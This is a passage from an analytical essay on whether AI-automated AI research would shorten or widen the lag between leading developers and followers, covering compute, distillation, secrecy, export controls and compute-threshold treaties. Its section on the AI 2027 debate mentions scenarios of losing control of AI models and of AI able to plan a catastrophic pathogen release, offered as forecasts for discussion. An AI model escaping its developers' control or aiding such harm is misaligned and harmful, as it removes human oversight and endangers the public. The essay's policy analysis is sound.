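3. Those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by e, which requires about 1/6.5, or 15%, more effort for each point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if adopting the newer model made its research 15% more productive. The actual gain seems to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If AI has since made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, their productivity has risen about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A doubling, which is closer to other estimates, would mean about 4% per point.

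The threshold is as uncertain as r. If efficiency rose 10-fold a year with the same growth in effort, r would be about 2.1. The threshold would then fall to 7%, and the staff's own figure would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest gains.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. AI is best at improvements that a program can check, such as faster code, and some of these offer only limited gains or affect only part of the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts".

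On fixed hardware, a boost that fades seems more likely than a lasting acceleration. Most central estimates of r are only slightly above 1, and accounting for experiments lowers them to below 1. But the estimates differ from 1 by little compared with their errors, and even a boost that fades could fit several years of ordinary progress into one year.

### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey of experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate forecasting), and a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Erdil gave an estimate in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026.

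| Forecaster | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | August 2025 | effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% |
| Superforecasters | August 2025 | the same | 8% |
| Davidson | 2025 | effective training compute rising 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware | 10–40% |
| Clark | May 2026 | an AI system able to build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% |
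| Erdil | November 2026 | an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | about 20% |

The METR survey predates most of the speed-up that Anthropic reported in 2026, so its figures would probably be higher today.

Patel announced a change of mind that same month in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. This doesn't necessarily contradict Erdil's 20%, because even if AI matched the best researchers, r could still be below 1, or a shortage of chips could limit its experiments.

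## Whether AI-accelerated research would shorten the lag

AI-accelerated research would shorten the lag only if it speeds up followers as well as the leader. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. AI speeds up research on efficiency.
2. The new methods also work in small training runs and small models.
3. Followers obtain those methods, or find equally good ones.
4. Followers don't run short of chips or data first.

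The first premise is already true to some degree, at least at Anthropic, but it may not stay true. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus on whether further automation would make progress accelerate or level off. The last two premises are the most doubtful, because leaders can keep their best methods and models to themselves and because automated research needs chips, which followers have fewer of.

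### Two developers

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve at that rate, with the follower 12 months, or 14 points, behind. Then suppose AI doubles the leader's pace to 28 points a year. The table shows their positions two years later, with scores measured from the leader's starting point.

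| What the follower does | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Also doubles its pace | +56 | +42 | 14 points | 6 months |
| Keeps its old pace | +56 | +14 | 42 points | 18 months |
| Copies each of the leader's advances after 12 months | +56 | +28 | 28 points | 12 months |

If both developers double their pace, the gap stays at 14 points, but the leader now covers 14 points in half the time, so the lag halves. If only the leader doubles its pace, the lag keeps growing by six months a year.

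A follower that copies everything from the leader lags by the time copying takes. Faster research by the leader then widens the gap in capability, and it shortens the lag only if it also makes copying faster.

The lag can also fall for a while before it grows. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower's rises by half, a 12-month lag drops to 8 months over the first eight months. It then rises by three months a year, returning to 12 months at the end of the second year. A falling lag early in an acceleration is therefore weak evidence that followers are keeping up.

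The frontier has sped up like this once before, when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that non-reasoning models had been improving by only 6 points a year. In March 2023, the best open-weight model in its table was 16 points behind GPT-4. By July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was 1 point behind the best closed model. Open-weight models have kept improving by about 14 points a year since then, but closed models now improve as fast, and the gap has reopened. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was almost 8 points behind when it was released in April 2026, and Kimi K3 was 5 points behind in July.

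When a new training method sped up the leaders, followers stopped catching up, even though they copied the method within months. The evidence is limited because each score could be off by two or three points and the speed-up did not come from automated research.

### Automated research needs chips

As long as people do the research, a developer with few chips can partly make up for the shortage by hiring good researchers. Once AI does the research, the number of chips a developer has also determines how many AI researchers it can run.

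In Kwa's rough formula, the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. If the follower has as many good researchers as the leader but a tenth of the chips, its research runs at 0.1^0.45, or 35%, of the leader's pace. If equally good AI does all the work at both companies, the follower also has a tenth of the labour, because it has a tenth of the chips to run the AI on, and its pace falls to 10%. The formula may not hold for such a large difference in chips, but the switch to AI labour would very likely still slow the follower relative to the leader.

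A tenfold difference in compute spending is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. The article adds that the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap doesn't, because leading companies can run more of the best AI systems on their own research.

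A shortage of chips pushes developers to look for savings, and DeepSeek found several. Leading developers may also avoid risky ideas because a failed training run costs them much more. But most of the biggest advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute.

Money can also widen the gap. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models two competing economies. In some simulations, the follower catches up as technology spreads. In others, the leader pulls steadily further ahead because it uses its profits to buy more hardware or learns from wider use of its AI, which can happen without any software feedback loop. The follower's countermeasures work much better while the gap is small. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour and tests very wide ranges of inputs, so the model shows what could happen but not how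 likely it is.

### Methods that suit small models

Most past efficiency gains in pretraining grew with the size of the training run, so leading developers benefited most. Small models gained most from better data and distillation. AI systems doing research might find more methods like these, because they can run thousands of small-model experiments that each need little compute. Mertens and colleagues suggest that repeated experiments are easier at small scale, and that this may explain why developers of smaller models seem to use compute more efficiently, but the pattern in their data is not statistically significant.

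But leaders would be the first to find methods that work best at scale, which Forethought expects to be easiest to spot in very large training runs. Followers would also gain less from these methods.

Small models can still improve quickly if followers fall behind, because leading developers make small models too. In July 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna scored 156.2 on the ECI, the same as the company's best model from five months earlier. If AI speeds up OpenAI's research, that delay could shrink without any other developer learning OpenAI's methods. But users can't download Luna, so this would shorten the delay before a capability becomes cheap to use, but not the delay before it is available in open weights or can be trained on a fixed budget.

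### How methods spread

Leading companies publish much less than they used to. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study of how models like GPT-3 spread, gave a 70% probability that the top three developers would become more closed. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that the leading companies had stopped publishing their advances, and predicted that open models would fall much further behind.

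Secrets get out in other ways. Aschenbrenner himself complained in Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* (2024) that nobody needed spies to learn them when they could "just go to any SF party". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways methods can leak. An important idea may be short enough to explain over the phone, and it exists in code, documents and many people's memories. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak adversaries could exploit careless conversation and other human failings.

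Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Rethink Priorities found that Google and DeepMind already had the skills and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but mainly lacked the insight that it would be so useful. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months.

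Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth as much compute. Even a follower that learned every method behind a model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new one, while the leader kept improving. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything. Leaders also copy, especially from open models, and researchers move between leaders and followers in both directions. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

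People disagree about how many valuable secrets the leading companies have. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) argues that there isn't much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. Mertens and colleagues find large differences between companies and conclude that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume. Both can be right, because the differences Mertens and colleagues measured matter most for small models and explain little of the progress at the frontier. But automated research could make secrets more valuable if it gives a leader a year's worth of new methods before any of them leak.

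#### Using the leader's model to overtake it

Whitfill makes the most direct argument that automated research would help followers. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. If OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8, a follower can use it to build GPT-9 without having paid for any of the earlier research, and could even take the lead.

Commenters replied that OpenAI could keep GPT-8 for its own use and sell something weaker, such as a less capable general model, a strong model for narrow tasks or products the AI has made. Or it could limit how much each customer uses GPT-8, which would matter if automated research takes a lot of compute. One commenter pointed out that the lead could also disappear if someone stole the model's weights.

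These replies are convincing as long as the leader can afford to give up the sales. Whether the lag shortens therefore depends on a business decision as much as on technology. A leader with rivals close behind may feel it has to sell its best model to pay for more chips, even though selling it would help those rivals.

#### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies allege that the companies used resellers to get around regional restrictions, and that distillation is "the critical core" of how they develop models.

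Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters found the practice widespread in industry after reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents for a November story, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). In one project, researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from o1 to make 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

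The agencies' own dates weaken their stronger claim. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but both came out more than six months after the original R1 and V3, so they could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 only five weeks before K3 came out, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, this data can only have affected the last part of K3's training.

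Late training can still matter a lot. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size with a sixth as many training tokens, partly through distillation. Epoch AI guesses from such cases that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage several-fold but doesn't remove it. Distillation may well be followers' largest single advantage, but they would still need good methods of their own, including large-scale reinforcement learning.

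### Secrecy, withheld models and export rules

A rough calculation shows how much withholding models could matter. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and better methods reach it immediately and cut the compute needed 3-fold a year. (The 10-fold working figure for catch-up already includes distillation.) Without distillation, the follower waits ln 10 / ln 3 years, or 25 months. If distillation from the leader's best model is worth a factor of 4, the disadvantage shrinks to 2.5-fold and the wait to 10 months. If the pace of research doubled, the compute needed would fall 9-fold a year instead of 3-fold.

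| | Follower can distil the best model | Leader withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| Research at the old pace | 10 months | 25 months |
| Research twice as fast | 5 months | 13 months |

In this example, if the leader stops selling its best model, the lag grows from 10 months to 13 even if research doubles in speed. In practice, the follower could still distil weaker models that are on sale, so withholding the best one would have a smaller effect.

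Keeping methods secret is harder than keeping a model off the market. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could quickly adopt basic protections and guard against insiders without changing too much about how they work. Stopping the most capable governments from stealing methods would probably require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. These measures would slow the leader's own research. Selling a product also reveals some secrets. For example, anyone can see that a model reasons before it answers.

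Limits on chip exports affect the fourth premise. A stolen training method is little use without the compute, data and engineers to apply it. The US government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips in November 2026. AsiaOne reports that distillation could undercut such limits, because one expensive query to an American model can produce an answer that a Chinese developer uses repeatedly. The limits would matter more if AI did most of the research, because a developer without enough chips couldn't run as many AI researchers.

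The lag to open weights also depends on whether anyone chooses to release a strong model. Meta once promoted open models but has since moved towards closed ones, while Baidu abandoned its closed approach after DeepSeek's success. Faster research could change such decisions, since developers that now give models away to gain users may stop if those models could automate their rivals' research.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, expects the best of them to fall behind in overall ability. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, 2026), he argues that they are more likely to keep up in narrow areas such as programming, where plenty of training data is public.

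### The debate over AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and lead to superintelligence within a few years. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, criticises it for mentioning open source only once, in passing. In the scenario, an AI system in February 2028 can plan the release of an artificial organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models stay a year behind, the critic argues, almost anyone could have that ability by February 2029. The scenario's characters also fear losing control of their models in 2027, and with the same one-year lag, people with no interest in safety could be running equally capable models in 2028.

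Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is "so long that it means irrelevance". He said a minor developer might release a model in 2028 as good as the leading developer's from February 2027, but by then many superintelligent systems would be helping the authorities to find terrorists, stop an outbreak or limit the damage. He was not confident of this, and said the team had thought about it only a little.

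They also disagreed about the years before superintelligence. Kokotajlo doubted that many groups want to build a dangerous virus and lack only the knowledge to do it, but he would worry far more if someone could show that ten such groups existed.

The critic replied that nobody had seriously justified the claim that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant. Kokotajlo answered that the claim follows from the scenario's assumption about how fast AI will improve, so the argument depends on that assumption. If the software feedback loop fades, as seems more likely on fixed hardware, a year's lead would matter much less than it does in the scenario.

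Much of the disagreement is about whether the lag or the gap matters more. Kokotajlo compares the two sides' power, which depends on the gap, while the critic asks when a fixed ability to do harm becomes widespread, which depends on the lag. Even a huge gap protects people only if the leader's systems are under control and used for defence, and if defence is possible at all. These are strong assumptions in the case of a pathogen that could destroy the biosphere.

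Another commenter questioned whether followers would stay a year behind. Developers had copied reasoning within months, and one team had spent only $4,500 to make a tiny model competitive with frontier models at school mathematics. If a single paper made the next breakthrough equally easy to copy, the leader's advantage could disappear. But the tiny model did very poorly at everything else, so the example is little evidence about broader abilities.

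### Compute thresholds

Many proposals for controlling AI would restrict training runs above a certain amount of compute. Governments would prohibit training above the threshold, move AI chips into monitored data centres and check one another's compliance. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) explains how more efficient training could defeat these restrictions. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, governments would have to keep lowering the threshold. Eventually, people could train such a model on a cluster too small to monitor. If one gaming card were enough, for example, the restrictions would probably become unworkable. Barnett, who works at MIRI, considers this kind of progress almost impossible to reverse, because people can't be made to forget a method.

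One proposed treaty would set the limit at 10^24 operations. Suppose that a dangerous capability would take 10^27 operations with today's methods. It would come under the limit once the requirement had fallen a thousandfold:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Research at the old pace | Research twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 8.8 years | 4.4 years |
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10-fold | 3.0 years | 1.5 years |
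| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months |

Barnett cites rates from 3- to 60-fold. The higher rates come from followers catching up with larger models, often by training on those models' outputs. If a firm limit on the size of training runs worked, nobody could train a larger model for others to copy, so the lower rates are more relevant. Because many past savings depended on growing training runs, Forethought expects such a limit to last longer than the usual estimates imply, so governments would have less need to restrict research.

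Automated research makes a ban harder to verify. Few people can advance the frontier today, so a government would have trouble recruiting them secretly, and interviews with researchers can help reveal violations. Neither safeguard works once AI can do the research. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and could then keep finding better methods without any large training run. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before such a model exists, since they could never be sure that every copy had been deleted. The paper recommends tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor their use. It gives no estimate of when it would be too late, and Barnett argues that this uncertainty is a reason to start early.

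### Time for defenders

The lag also determines how long defenders have before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. Suppose a new model can find serious flaws in common software, and fixing them takes nine months. Defenders would finish three months early if the lag were 12 months, but if it were six, attackers would have three months to exploit the remaining flaws. Faster AI research might also speed up repairs, but testing and installing updates still takes time, especially in hospitals or power stations.

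Withholding a model can give defenders more time, as Anthropic tried to do when it first offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Lambert considers it a blessing that open developers need 6 to 18 months to reproduce a closed model's capability. That estimate is longer than most measured lags, including the four to seven months that government and independent testers found for hacking. The extra time helps only if defenders use it to fix software, and Lambert asks how much important software people can fix in a few months and how much will never be fixed.

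The cost of hardware gives defenders some extra time after an open release. Lambert guesses that a model as large as Mythos would need about 100 high-end Nvidia chips, costing about $10,000 a day, which would exclude most amateurs but not governments or well-funded criminals. This protection wouldn't last long if prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured. The same capability would then cost about $770 a day a year later, and faster research would probably lower the cost further.

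Delaying open models has a downside for defenders too. Most organisations can't get early access to a closed model like Mythos Preview, but Lambert suggests they could adapt a strong open model to find and fix flaws in their own software.
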